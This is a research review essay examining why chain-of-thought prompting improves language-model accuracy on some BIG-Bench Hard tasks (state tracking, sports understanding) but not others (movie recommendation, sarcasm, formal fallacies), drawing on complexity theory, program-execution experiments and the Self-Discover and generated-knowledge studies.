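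Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for two tasks closer to school mathematics: evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations. A transformer of fixed depth cannot answer these directly at every input length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in that length. If it can write out its working, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, with a width that doesn't depend on the length of the problem. In the arithmetic construction, each step carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression.

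These impossibility results depend on the standard conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that allows circuit depth to grow slowly with the input length. They also concern the best possible weights, so they do not show that training finds weights that use the steps well.

Li, Liu and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch, including some that had to compose a series of rearrangements of five objects. The models learned this task well with CoT, but without it their accuracy mostly stayed around 20 per cent, which is chance. Worked solutions might help only because they give the model more to learn from. To test this, the team trained other models to predict the same partial results but did not let them read those results back. These models did worse than the ones with CoT, especially when they had few layers, so the advantage came at least partly from reusing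 written results.

The impossibility result covers the five-object and seven-object versions of the BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) task but not the three-object version. Rearrangements of three or four objects have a simpler mathematical structure, so circuits of fixed depth can compose any number of them.

Even for the larger versions, the theorem shows only that a given transformer must fail on some sufficiently long input. A related theorem gives an explicit threshold, and Kurtulush used it to calculate how long a prompt must be before failure is guaranteed. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the required number of tokens has more than 10³⁴ digits. The benchmark prompts had a few hundred to a few thousand tokens.

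The theory also predicts poorly which BBH tasks gain from written steps. In complexity terms, evaluating Boolean expressions of unlimited length is as hard as the arithmetic that Feng and colleagues studied. Yet when text-davinci-003 answered directly, it got 88 per cent of the Boolean expressions right and none of the multi-step arithmetic. The size of the numbers and the length of the expressions probably matter more here than the complexity class.

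Kurtulush partly filled this gap by comparing direct answering with CoT prompting on questions that needed different numbers of dependent steps. As the number of steps rose, accuracy fell steadily with direct answering but stayed roughly flat with CoT. On two mathematics benchmarks, CoT raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points for all three models tested. These results fit the mechanism at ordinary prompt lengths, but the classification of the benchmarks by type of computation was weakly supported. Labels from a language model used as a judge often differed from Kurtulush's, with an agreement score of 0.29 against a target of 0.7.

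Lack of practice at answering directly might also explain such gaps. Kurtulush cites a relevant earlier experiment in which Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It solved 5.2 per cent of them, compared with 20.6 per cent when they trained it to write the steps.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

A written solution both sets out what to calculate and carries out the calculation. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) separated these functions on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and a version with larger numbers) and two sets of logic problems (ContextHub and FOLIO).

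The comparison covered five settings. Two were direct answering and ordinary CoT prompting. In the other three, the model first wrote a formal plan, which was a Python program for mathematics or a set of logical formulas for logic. It then either answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed the plan to an external solver, which was a Python interpreter for mathematics and an automated theorem prover for logic. For example, in one problem, Courtney reports 48 people and Kelly objects that this overstates the number by 20 per cent. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40.

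For many of the datasets and models, a plan alone produced less than half of the gain over direct answering. The rest appeared only when the model also worked through the plan in writing, and this pattern was clearest on the mathematics problems. The external solver did better still in most cases, even though Sprague and colleagues scored any plan it could not parse as a wrong answer, or as a random guess on multiple-choice questions.

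The setting where the model writes a plan and then answers immediately also helps rule out a simpler explanation, that any extra text helps because it gives the model more forward passes before it answers. A plan is extra text, but it contains no intermediate results. Wei and colleagues had tested this explanation more directly in their original CoT paper by having the model write a row of dots before its answer. The model did no better than when it answered directly.

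The Chain of Code experiments by Li and colleagues allow a similar comparison on BBH itself. Text-davinci-003 writes a program for each question, and the variants below differ only in what runs it. In the full method, Python runs some lines and the model supplies the results of others, such as a line that checks whether a sentence is sarcastic. The program then continues with the model's answer.

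| Method | Algorithmic tasks (%) | Natural-language tasks (%) | Tracking shuffled objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 41 | 67 | 25 |
| CoT prompting | 71 | 74 | 72 |
| Program, then the model gives the result at once | 50 | 63 | 24 |
| Program, then the model tracks the variables in writing | 58 | 68 | 71 |
| Program run by Python alone | 80 | 18 | 96 |
| Program run by Python and the model together | 95 | 74 | 100 |

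The last column is close to a controlled test of why written steps help. Given a program that described exactly what to do, the model still scored no better than chance when it had to state the result immediately. When it wrote down the variables as they changed, its accuracy rose by 47 points to 71 per cent, almost the same as with ordinary CoT prompting. The program supplied the plan in both cases, so the gain comes from carrying out the plan in writing.

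Across all 11 algorithmic tasks, CoT prompting gained 30 points, a little over half of the full method's 54. Python alone averaged only 80 per cent because it scored zero on logical deduction and navigate. On the natural-language tasks, the full method and CoT prompting had the same average, so exact execution added nothing overall, although some tasks' scores rose and others fell.

On multi-step arithmetic, tracking variables scored zero, while CoT prompting scored 48 per cent. Python can evaluate an entire arithmetic expression in one line, so a line-by-line record of such a program probably contains no partial results. Written steps help only if they divide the calculation into pieces small enough for the model to do in one pass.

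### Why two algorithmic tasks did not gain

Boolean expressions, one of the two algorithmic tasks that did not gain from CoT prompting, left text-davinci-003 little room for improvement. The expressions are short, and many have shortcuts. Anything joined to False by "and" is false, so the model can often ignore half of an expression. The model still got 11 per cent of the answers wrong with CoT prompting, but only 5 per cent wrong when it tracked the variables of a program. The ordinary written steps therefore either failed to correct some avoidable errors or replaced them with new ones.

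Word sorting had plenty of room for improvement, but accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent. A likely reason is that errors build up, since a list counts as correct only if every word is in its place. If a model places each word correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a list of *n* words right with probability *pⁿ*. For ten words, a 93 per cent chance of placing each word correctly gives only 48 per cent of lists correct, while a 99 per cent chance gives 90 per cent.

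Direct answering also has an unusual advantage on word sorting. The answer is a list, so the model runs at least one forward pass per word and can use the words it has already placed. Sorting also doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps. A word's position depends only on how many of the other words come before it alphabetically, and a model could make those comparisons in parallel. This explanation is incomplete, because fixed-depth circuits can also match brackets, yet CoT prompting still helped a lot on the Dyck languages task.

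Another source of error is that models do not see words letter by letter. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, whose tokens held about three English characters on average, on tasks such as counting the characters in a word. With reasoning switched off and no exemplars, counting accuracy fell from 97.7 per cent for words of one token to 46.2 per cent for words of six or more. Switching reasoning on improved counting, but it lowered one model's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95.2 to 88.6 per cent when the prompt had four exemplars. If a model misreads the letters, writing out its comparisons gives it more chances to copy the mistake. *SyntaxBench* did not test alphabetical sorting, so misread letters are a plausible but untested contributor to the flat result.

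### Where longer chains break down

Accumulating errors also limit how far written steps can extend a model's abilities. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave 12 models puzzles in which they had to turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. They measured difficulty by the fewest swaps needed to solve the puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of the puzzles that needed ten swaps, 34 per cent at 30 swaps and under 10 per cent beyond 50. Accuracy fell below 50 per cent at between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model.

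They modelled the chance of an error at step *d* as ε₀ + γ*d*/*L*, where ε₀ is a base rate and γ/*L* is the amount by which the rate rises with each step. The probability of completing *m* steps without an error is then at most

exp(−*m*ε₀ − γ*m*(*m* + 1)/(2*L*)).

For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues set ε₀ at 0.02 and γ/*L* at 0.001. The formula then gives an accuracy of 89 per cent for five steps, 50 per cent for 22 and 34 per cent for 30. With a constant error rate of 2 per cent per step, accuracy at 30 steps would be 55 per cent. They fitted the formula to the measured results, so the close match is not independent confirmation, but a statistical test rejected a constant error rate. They suggest that attention becomes more diffuse as the text grows, which makes it harder for the model to find the current state among the earlier ones. Their evidence is a correlation, which could arise without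 a causal link because attention and accuracy both change with the length of the chain.

The failed solutions seem to result from bookkeeping errors. The model mixed up positions in the ordering in 35 per cent of them and applied a swap wrongly in another 27 per cent. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,000 correct solutions raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points. With access to an exact solver, the 12 models scored between 76 and 94 per cent on puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, compared with 17 to 42 per cent when they wrote out the steps themselves.

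These puzzles are harder than tracking shuffled objects because the model has to find the swaps as well as follow them, so the horizon of 19 to 31 steps may underestimate how long models can track objects when they are given the swaps. The models tested are also older than the strongest current ones. The shape of the decline still helps explain the large gains on BBH, where most questions need only a few steps. Even a few dependent steps are difficult in a single pass, but few errors build up over that length when the model writes the steps out.

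### What do the exemplars contribute?

Schaeffer and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex on all 23 BBH tasks using exemplars they had rewritten to include nonsensical steps but still end in the correct answer. One Boolean exemplar reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives, then gets back to the correct answer through another equally bad step. On average, Codex did nearly as well with the invalid exemplars as with valid ones, and better than with direct answering. This suggests that most of the benefit does not come from learning valid reasoning from the exemplars.

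The original exemplars also contained errors. Besides the arithmetic slip described earlier, an exemplar for navigate puts the walker at (0, 7) when the correct position is (0, 0). For web of lies, the correction that Schaeffer and colleagues print changes only a misspelt name.

Codex may have written valid steps despite the faulty exemplars. An exemplar with a bad step still shows the model what to write down, in what order and how to finish. A model that can already evaluate "not" can follow that outline and fill it in correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues compared final answers, which do not show how often Codex copied the faulty logic. They also tested only one model.

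Removing the outline reduces the gain from CoT far more. When Li and colleagues used exemplars from other tasks, text-davinci-003's gain shrank from 17 points to 5. Its accuracy fell to 55 per cent with CoT prompting and to 50 per cent with direct answering. Most of this model's gain therefore depended on exemplars that showed a procedure for the task. The effect was smaller for GPT-4, whose gain fell from 19 points to 14. It was also small for text-davinci-003 on grade-school mathematics, where the gain fell from 47 points to 41, presumably because the model had already learned how to approach such problems.

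The finding that written steps mainly help with execution needs qualifying, because on BBH people wrote the plan for each task and put it in the prompt. A model that could not have devised the plan can still gain a lot by carrying it out, and it then receives credit on the benchmark for both devising the plan and executing it.

Another experiment raises doubts about whether the order of the steps matters. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had a model write out its reasoning, altered the text and then asked a model for the answer. In one set-up, accuracy was 49.9 per cent without the reasoning and 84.2 per cent with it. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy only to 83.5 per cent, and it was still 69.6 per cent with all the words in random order. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little difference, so the model was not simply copying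 a conclusion.

However, Wang and Wei shuffled finished chains that already contained every intermediate result, so they tested how a model reads a chain, not the serial work it does while writing one. Their main tests also used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, logic and medicine, where several separate considerations may point to the same option. Order should matter more for state tracking. If someone shuffled the rows of the table about Alice, Bob and Claire and removed the labels, a reader could not tell which row was last. Wang and Wei found the same general pattern on open-ended mathematics problems, but they did not test any BBH task.

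If reasoning means working through a procedure in which each step uses earlier results, the shuffled-objects comparison is good evidence that the model reasons and benefits from doing so. The gain on algorithmic tasks is weak evidence of reasoning in the sense of choosing the procedure or recognising when a step doesn't follow. The prompt supplies much of the procedure, faulty logic in the exemplars does little harm, and a Python interpreter, which can do neither, carries out the steps better than the model.

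## Does the reasoning chain leave out knowledge that the task needs?

The reasoning chain leaves out needed knowledge on some tasks, but this is not a good general explanation for the failures of chain-of-thought prompting on BIG-Bench Hard. Sports understanding is the clearest case, because models do much better when the chain states which sport each phrase belongs to. On movie recommendation, a model that wrote down facts about the films did no better than when it answered directly. On hyperbaton, which tests adjective order, stating the rule helped an older model only when a Python interpreter applied it.

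### The Self-Discover paper

The claim comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced a prompting method named Self-Discover. The method starts from 39 general pieces of advice, or reasoning modules, such as "Let's think step by step" and a suggestion to break the problem into smaller parts. For each task, the model sees a few questions without their answers and goes through three stages:

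1. It selects the modules that look useful for the task.
2. It adapts their wording to the task.
3. It implements them as a plan, which is a list of headings in JSON, a standard format for named fields. A human-written plan for a different task shows it the format.

The model then answers every question in the task by filling in the headings. Making the plan takes three extra calls to the model per task. All the questions share one plan, so it can't contain the facts that a particular question needs and can only lead the model to write them.

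Zhou and colleagues ran the full comparison on Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's GPT-4, using zero-shot prompts for direct answering and CoT. PaLM 2-L averaged 56 per cent on BBH with direct answering, 60 with CoT and 67 with Self-Discover. GPT-4 averaged 58, 75 and 81.

They also broke down PaLM 2-L's improvement by the four task categories and found that Self-Discover helped most on tasks that need world knowledge, such as sports understanding, movie recommendation and ruin names. They suggested that CoT alone "might miss key knowledge", whereas a plan that combines several modules approaches the question from several perspectives. The table gives accuracy on those three tasks and on three others that help in judging this explanation.

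| Task | PaLM 2-L, direct (%) | PaLM 2-L, CoT (%) | PaLM 2-L, Self-Discover (%) | GPT-4, direct (%) | GPT-4, CoT (%) | GPT-4, Self-Discover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports understanding | 44 | 47 | 89 | 54 | 61 | 90 |
| Movie recommendation | 83 | 54 | 66 | 70 | 70 | 86 |
| Ruin names | 79 | 58 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 97 |
| Object counting | 27 | 44 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Web of lies | 54 | 42 | 67 | 15 | 80 | 71 |
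| Snarks | 58 | 62 | 86 | 73 | 89 | 97 |

### Other explanations for the improvement

A method can beat CoT without supplying any fact that the chain left out. Zhou and colleagues do not report checking whether the BBH chains contained the facts they needed. The outputs they annotated by hand came from MATH, a set of competition problems, where about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from calculation errors and the rest from faulty plans. The BBH chains they print side by side are for a geometric shapes question, which the CoT chain gets wrong by treating a closed path as open. That is an error in reading the path, not a gap in world knowledge.

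The breakdown by category is also less stable than it looks. The averages below are calculated from the paper's task scores, grouped into the four categories given earlier.

| Category | Tasks | PaLM 2-L, Self-Discover minus CoT (points) | GPT-4, Self-Discover minus CoT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 10 | +1.7 | −0.8 |
| Language understanding | 3 | +12.7 | +8.3 |
| World knowledge | 9 | +15.9 | +5.3 |
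| Multilingual | 1 | +12.0 | +20.0 |

World-knowledge tasks improve the most for PaLM 2-L but rank third for GPT-4. The PaLM 2-L lead depends on one task, sports understanding. Without it, the world-knowledge improvement drops to 12.6 points, almost exactly the same as for language understanding. The GPT-4 figures may be imprecise. More than half of the task scores are multiples of ten, which suggests that some tasks had small samples.

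Some of the largest improvements over CoT came on tasks where missing knowledge is an unlikely cause of CoT's errors. PaLM 2-L improved by 25 points on web of lies and by 24 on snarks, neither of which needs much world knowledge. Its 26-point improvement on object counting could equally come from more careful counting or from added knowledge.

Self-Discover also shows the model several of a task's questions before it makes its plan, while zero-shot CoT shows it only the question it has to answer. This could matter a great deal for sports understanding, because the task uses a loose standard of plausibility, as in the Bam Adebayo item. A chain that rejected that sentence because of his team's conference would get the answer wrong by using more knowledge than the task requires. PaLM 2-L scored 44 and 47 per cent on this task, where guessing scores 50, as one would expect from a model that doesn't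 interpret the question correctly.

*Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (Gunasekara and Ratnayake, 2025), a follow-up study, offers some support for this reading. It compared two ways of planning with two open models, Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral-Large. In the original method, the model writes one plan for the whole task after seeing ten unlabelled questions. In the new method, it writes a plan for each question. On sports understanding, Llama scored 87 per cent with the shared plan and 71 per cent with a JSON plan for each question, while Mistral scored 86 and 75. When the models also saw five other questions before writing each JSON plan, Llama's score rose to 75 and Mistral's to 78, although increases this small could be due to chance.

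The study mainly compared JSON plans with plans in ordinary prose, and prose did better. With no other questions in the prompt, it raised the BBH average from 85.1 to 87.3 per cent for Llama and from 83.1 to 85.6 for Mistral. On MATH, the gains were 12 and 9 points respectively. The rigid format is therefore unlikely to explain why Self-Discover worked, though the content of the plan still may. Gunasekara and Ratnayake did not test direct answering or ordinary CoT, so their results do not show whether ordinary chains omit facts.

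Self-Discover also produces longer answers than CoT, but length alone probably doesn't explain its gains, at least on sports understanding. In the row-of-dots test by Wei and colleagues, Google's LaMDA 137B scored 61.6 per cent on this task, compared with 59.5 with direct answering and 85.8 with CoT. A longer answer can still help by giving the model room for more facts or more checks, and the Self-Discover results do not separate those effects.

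### Sports understanding with and without the facts

Few-shot CoT prompts give a much better test because researchers can change what the exemplars' chains contain. With three ordinary exemplars, text-davinci-003 rose from 72 to 96 per cent on sports understanding. The exemplars show the model that it should write down which sport the athlete plays and which sport the action belongs to.

In the sports understanding task, the model judges whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. To answer directly, it has to recall Murray's sport, recall which sport has a line from which a player can be perfect, and compare the two before it writes anything. A CoT answer first states that Murray is a basketball player, then that being perfect from the line is part of basketball. The model then only has to compare two sports that are already in the text, and the answer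 is yes. Sports understanding therefore resembles an algorithmic task whose inputs come from memory, and writing down intermediate results helps in both for the same reason.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, changed one feature of these exemplars at a time and measured the effect on PaLM-62B.

| What the exemplars' chains contain | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No chain (direct answering) | 71.1 |
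| The player's sport, then the action's sport | 93.7 |
| The same, with a placeholder in place of the action | 92.1 |
| The same facts in a mixture of wordings | 79.0 |
| Only the statement that both belong to the same sport | 74.1 |
| Facts about a different, invented player and action | 69.2 |
| The usual facts in reversed word order | 68.3 |
| The action assigned to the wrong sport | 46.0 |

The row where the chain says only that both parts belong to the same sport, without naming it, comes closest to testing omitted knowledge directly. Accuracy there is 20 points lower than with the full chain. The Chain of Code experiments by Li and colleagues found a similar difference in text-davinci-003, which scored 74 per cent when it had to give a program's result at once and 93 per cent when it wrote down the program's variables as they changed.

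The model also has to write out the facts about a question before answering it. Wei and colleagues tested whether CoT exemplars help simply by making the model recall relevant knowledge. They moved the reasoning in the exemplars after the answer, so the model still saw the same sports facts in its prompt. LaMDA scored 63.0 per cent, little better than with direct answering.

Word order had a large effect. In the reversed version, the chain reads "A basketball player Jamal Murray is", so the model has to produce the sport before it has written the name. Accuracy fell below that of direct answering, even though the name is already in the question. The mixture of wordings lost 15 points, although each chain made a true statement about the sport. Exemplars therefore both remind the model to include facts and provide a sentence pattern that makes each fact easy to retrieve and compare.

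The high scores imply that the models had already stored nearly all the facts. Suppose a chain names each of the two sports correctly with probability *r* and then compares them without error. On plausible sentences, both sports must be right, so accuracy is about *r*². On implausible ones, a wrongly named sport will usually still differ from the other, so accuracy is close to 100 per cent. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy is about (1 + *r*²)/2, and text-davinci-003's score of 96 per cent gives an *r* of about 0.96. Its much lower score with direct answering came from failing to retrieve or combine these facts.

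### Absent, unwritten and wrong facts

A model may lack a fact, such as João Moutinho's sport, or know it but fail to retrieve it. If the model never learned the fact, it has to come from an outside source. If the model knows Jamal Murray's sport but goes straight to a conclusion, a prompt that asks for the sport may be enough. A model can also write a wrong fact, for example that Murray plays soccer, and then reason correctly from it to a wrong answer.

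Zhou and colleagues seem to have in mind facts that the reasoning chain leaves unwritten. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), a survey, gives the example of asking a model whether a tank or a car is more likely to pass through an infinitely wide entrance. With a standard prompt, most of the model's answers overlook the height of the entrance. When the model first generates relevant information, it takes height into account. Any model that can discuss tanks presumably knows that they have a height, so the omission is a failure to bring up a known fact. The example is only an illustration and does not measure how often such omissions occur.

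Wrong facts in the exemplars can reduce accuracy more than omitted ones. In the experiment by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, exemplars that assigned the action to the wrong sport lowered accuracy on sports understanding to 46 per cent, 25 points below direct answering. Wrong sums in the exemplars for grade-school mathematics lowered accuracy only from 27.4 to 24.4 per cent. A model that has seen a wrong sum can still calculate the next one correctly, since the numbers are in the question, but the false statements about sports change the information that the final comparison uses.

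A model can use a fact without writing it down. Text-davinci-003 got 85 per cent on movie recommendation when it answered directly, with no written reasoning. So when a chain leaves out a relevant fact, the omission may not have caused the error. To test whether it did, researchers could take questions that the model gets wrong with CoT, find the fact missing from each chain, and check whether the model can state it when asked separately. They could then insert the fact into the chain and see whether the answer changes. Inserting an irrelevant true statement into other chains would show how much of the change came from the fact itself.

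### Movie recommendation

Zhou and colleagues' explanation that the chains omit needed facts can't by itself account for the results on movie recommendation. On PaLM 2-L, accuracy fell from 83 per cent with direct answering to 54 per cent with CoT, and recovered only to 66 per cent with Self-Discover. Omitted facts can explain why written steps fail to help, but not why accuracy fell by 29 points, because direct answering omits every fact. Something in the chains, such as a false statement or a poor criterion for similarity, must have led the model away from answers it would otherwise have got right. Some chains may also have ended without choosing an option, which would count as an error. Accuracy on ruin names, a humour task, fell by a similar 21 points with CoT, though Self-Discover scored higher than direct answering on that task.

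GPT-4's results fit the claim better. It scored 70 per cent on movie recommendation with both direct answering and CoT, and 86 per cent with Self-Discover. The Self-Discover plan may have led it to write useful facts about the films or to compare the options more evenly, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

Li and colleagues came closer to testing the role of facts on this task. Their program has the model list each film's genre and year before it picks the most similar option. One question asks for a film like *Batman*, *The Mask*, *The Fugitive* and *Pretty Woman*, and the answer is *The Lion King*. Writing down this information did not help text-davinci-003, which scored 80 per cent with the full method, compared with 81 with CoT and 85 with direct answering.

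The example suggests why. *The Lion King* is an animated musical, while the four films in the question are a superhero film, a comedy, a thriller and a romance, so genre gives little reason to choose it. But the films were all popular Hollywood releases from around the same time, and a general sense of which films go together may capture this better than a list of attributes. A chain can state true facts and still leave out the ones that matter. On this task it isn't obvious in advance which facts matter, so an instruction to write down more knowledge will not necessarily produce them.

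### Hyperbaton and the adjective rule

Hyperbaton tests a rule that is easy to state: English adjectives usually come in the order opinion, size, age, shape, colour, origin, material and purpose. The model has to decide which of two phrases follows this order. Text-davinci-003 scored 63 per cent with direct answering and 64 per cent with CoT, both a little above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

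Li and colleagues show a program that includes the rule for adjective order and numbers the adjective types from 1 to 8. In one question, the model must choose between "small grey square cloth Japanese shoe" and "small square grey Japanese cloth shoe". The model supplies the type of each adjective, then Python looks up the numbers and counts how often they rise from one adjective to the next.

| Phrase | Numbers for the five adjectives | Rises |
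|---|---|---|
| Small grey square cloth Japanese shoe | 2, 5, 4, 7, 6 | 2 |
| Small square grey Japanese cloth shoe | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 |

The second phrase has more rises, so the program correctly picks it. Accuracy was 98 per cent when Python and the model shared the work in this way. At first, the rule seems to be the knowledge that the ordinary chains needed.

Two other variants of the method rule out that simple reading, because the program stated the rule in them too, yet accuracy was no better than with direct answering. The model scored 62 per cent when it had to follow the whole program itself and write down the variables, and 55 per cent when it gave the result at once. Nor did it lack knowledge about the adjectives, since the 98 per cent score depended on its classifying them correctly. The model had difficulty applying the rule, which meant keeping the types in order, turning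 them into numbers and comparing neighbours without error.

Hyperbaton is therefore better evidence of a failure of execution than of omitted knowledge. It is classed as a natural-language task, but once the model has classified the adjectives, only a short procedure remains. Newer models can often carry out that procedure in writing. The Sonnet model did so with Cohen and Cohen's rewritten chains, reaching 98 per cent, and Llama-3.1-405B did so with a shared Self-Discover plan in Gunasekara and Ratnayake's tests.

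### Prompts that produce the facts first

If unwritten facts are the problem, having a model write relevant facts before it answers should help. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* on four sets of commonsense and science questions outside BBH. They gave GPT-3 five human-written examples of a question paired with a useful fact, then had it generate up to 20 statements for each new question. The facts in the examples were written so as not to give away the answer. For a question about how many wings penguins have, the statement was "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird."

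A second model then answered the question once with each statement and once without any. The final answer was the one to which the model gave the highest probability in any single attempt. To check that the extra text alone did not explain the results, Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure with random sentences from GPT-3.

| Questions | Answering model | No statements (%) | Random sentences (%) | Generated facts (%) | Retrieved facts (%) |
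|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense (numbers of everyday things) | T5-11b | 67.5 | 68.5 | 78.0 | – |
| CommonsenseQA | T5-11b | 39.9 | 21.8 | 47.3 | – |
| QASC (school science) | T5-11b | 48.2 | 49.4 | 58.3 | 76.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned | 85.2 | 85.4 | 85.3 | – |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Unicorn, fine-tuned | 69.9 | 70.4 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| QASC (school science) | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 82.2 | 84.0 | 90.1 |

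Generated facts raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points for T5-11b, which had not been trained on these tasks. Random sentences raised it by at most about one point and greatly lowered it on CommonsenseQA, so the content of the facts mattered. Models already trained on the tasks gained much less, and almost nothing on CommonsenseQA.

QASC can be used to compare supplying the right facts with having a model generate them, because each question comes with two facts that together give the answer. Supplying these facts raised T5-11b's accuracy by 28.7 points, while statements generated by GPT-3 raised it by 10.2, about a third as much. Even with the right facts, T5-11b got 23 per cent of the questions wrong, so it still made some errors in combining or applying them.

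In most of these tests, GPT-3 wrote the facts and another model used them, so the improvement may have come from facts the answering model had never learned. But in one test, GPT-3 improved by 9 points on NumerSense when it used statements it had generated itself, so it evidently had useful knowledge that it had not used when answering directly.

Liu and colleagues also had two experts rate statements that had changed an answer on NumerSense or QASC, without telling them whether the change was for the better. The experts judged 83 per cent of the statements factually correct, 72 per cent helpful and 13 per cent harmful. They rated 93 per cent of the statements that had corrected an answer as helpful. Of those that had made a correct answer wrong, they rated 21 per cent helpful and 39 per cent harmful, and most of the harmful ones were false. Getting a model to write more facts therefore also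 gives it more chances to write a wrong one, and accuracy on QASC began to fall when the number of statements rose above 20.

*Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) applied a similar idea to factual questions that a model must answer without looking anything up. The model first recites a relevant passage from memory and then answers from it. This improved results across three models and three sets of questions, and using several different recitations could improve them further. The method cannot provide facts newer than the model's training data.

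These experiments compared fact-first prompts with answering without such facts, not with ordinary CoT, so they do not measure how often an ordinary chain leaves out a needed fact. They make it plausible that CoT would do better on questions where one or two identifiable facts decide the answer, as in sports understanding, provided the model can recall them correctly. But nobody has identified a short list of facts that decides the answer in movie recommendation.

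## Why do steps add little when the answer is a human judgement?

Written steps add little on these tasks mainly because the answer depends on one judgement, such as whether a sentence sounds sarcastic, and the steps don't make that judgement easier. This explanation fits some tasks better than others, and it doesn't explain why chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting also didn't help on formal fallacies, where the answers depend on logic rather than on what people think.

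The table shows six of the ten tasks on which text-davinci-003's scores stayed flat. The program column gives its scores when it ran part of a program itself and Python ran the rest. Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) report the GPT-4 scores in *Orca*, a paper about a small model of that name. They prompted GPT-4 to answer directly, without exemplars.

| Task | Average human (%) | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | Program (%) | GPT-4, direct (%) |
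|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgement | 70 | 64 | 64 | 56 | 59.9 |
| Snarks | 77 | 70 | 71 | 76 | 87.6 |
| Ruin names | 78 | 76 | 70 | 55 | 89.1 |
| Disambiguation QA | 67 | 70 | 68 | 71 | 69.2 |
| Salient translation error detection | 37 | 66 | 61 | 58 | 62.4 |
| Formal fallacies | 91 | 56 | 56 | 55 | 64.4 |

### What a chain can say about each task

Disambiguation QA shows the problem most clearly. In one item that Kearns reprints, a chief tells a counselor "that they took the day off", and the model has to say who took it or that the sentence is ambiguous. The listed answer is the chief. In a chain of thought, the model can replace "they" with each person, but both resulting sentences are grammatical and describe possible events. Choosing the chief depends on a sense that people usually report their own days off, and writing out the alternatives doesn't supply it.

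The program that Li and colleagues give for this task has the same limitation. In their example, a homeowner asks an inspector whether the house "they had purchased" is sound. The program writes one version of the sentence with the homeowner as the buyer and one with the inspector. The model judges whether the pronoun can refer to the buyer named in each version, and the program chooses "ambiguous" unless exactly one version passes. The program's other steps are bookkeeping. Text-davinci-003 scored 71 per cent this way, compared with 70 when it answered directly.

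The snarks prompt already includes a dictionary definition of sarcasm, so the chain doesn't need to include one. For the sentence that calls having interests "a huge waste", the steps could be that the literal meaning is negative, that the speaker doesn't believe it, and that the sentence is therefore sarcastic. The only hard step is working out what the speaker believes, and a model that can do that has already detected the sarcasm.

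In causal judgement, careful reasoning can even lead to the wrong answer. One story describes a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. One day both do, the machine short-circuits, and the question is whether the black wire caused this. Step-by-step reasoning could show that both wires were necessary and neither was enough alone, which gives no reason to treat them differently and suggests "yes". But the task is to predict what a typical person would say, and people tend to blame the part that was out of place, so the expected answer is probably "no".

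The ruin names task gives the model more to work out in steps. In one item, it must choose the humorous edit of "whitesnake" from "whitesnape", "whitesnapke", "whitesnuake" and "mwhitesnake". It could reason that only the first contains a recognisable name, Snape from the Harry Potter books. When several edits produce real words, though, the model still has to decide which is funny.

Text-davinci-003 scored 21 points lower on ruin names with a program than with direct answering. That drop is about five standard errors, which makes it far stronger evidence of harm than the six-point drop with CoT. A program probably has to turn the joke into an explicit test, and a test that is easy to write, such as whether the edit makes a real word, misses much of what makes a name funny.

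Salient translation error detection depends less on taste. The model compares a German sentence with a faulty English translation and names the type of error. If the translation changes a date, listing the differences step by step should reveal it. Naming the type is harder when one change could count as two, such as a missing adjective that both drops a word and alters a description. Listing differences evidently didn't improve accuracy overall, though neither the program nor CoT lowered it by a statistically significant amount.

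### Formal fallacies as a counterexample

Formal fallacies needs no intuition about people. Pawitan and Holmes (2025) reprint an item about shoppers in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*. In simpler words, its premises are:

1. Everyone who uses Nag Champa soap uses Kiss My Face soap.
2. Everyone who rarely uses John Frieda shampoo uses Mrs. Meyer's soap, Nag Champa soap or René Furterer shampoo.
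3. Nobody who uses Mrs. Meyer's soap uses Kiss My Face soap.

The conclusion is that everyone who rarely uses John Frieda shampoo either doesn't use Kiss My Face soap or does use René Furterer shampoo. The argument is invalid because a shopper who rarely uses John Frieda and regularly uses only the Nag Champa and Kiss My Face soaps would satisfy all three premises but not the conclusion.

Restating the premises is easy, but it doesn't show which shopper to imagine. If a chain goes straight from the premises to a verdict of valid or invalid, it omits the search for a counterexample, which is most of the work. This omission would explain the flat result, although nobody seems to have checked the chains for it. The program results are consistent with this explanation. Li and colleagues class the programs for this task among those the model has to execute, so the verdict still came from the model.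 Accuracy stayed between 54 and 56 per cent in every variant that let the model supply results.

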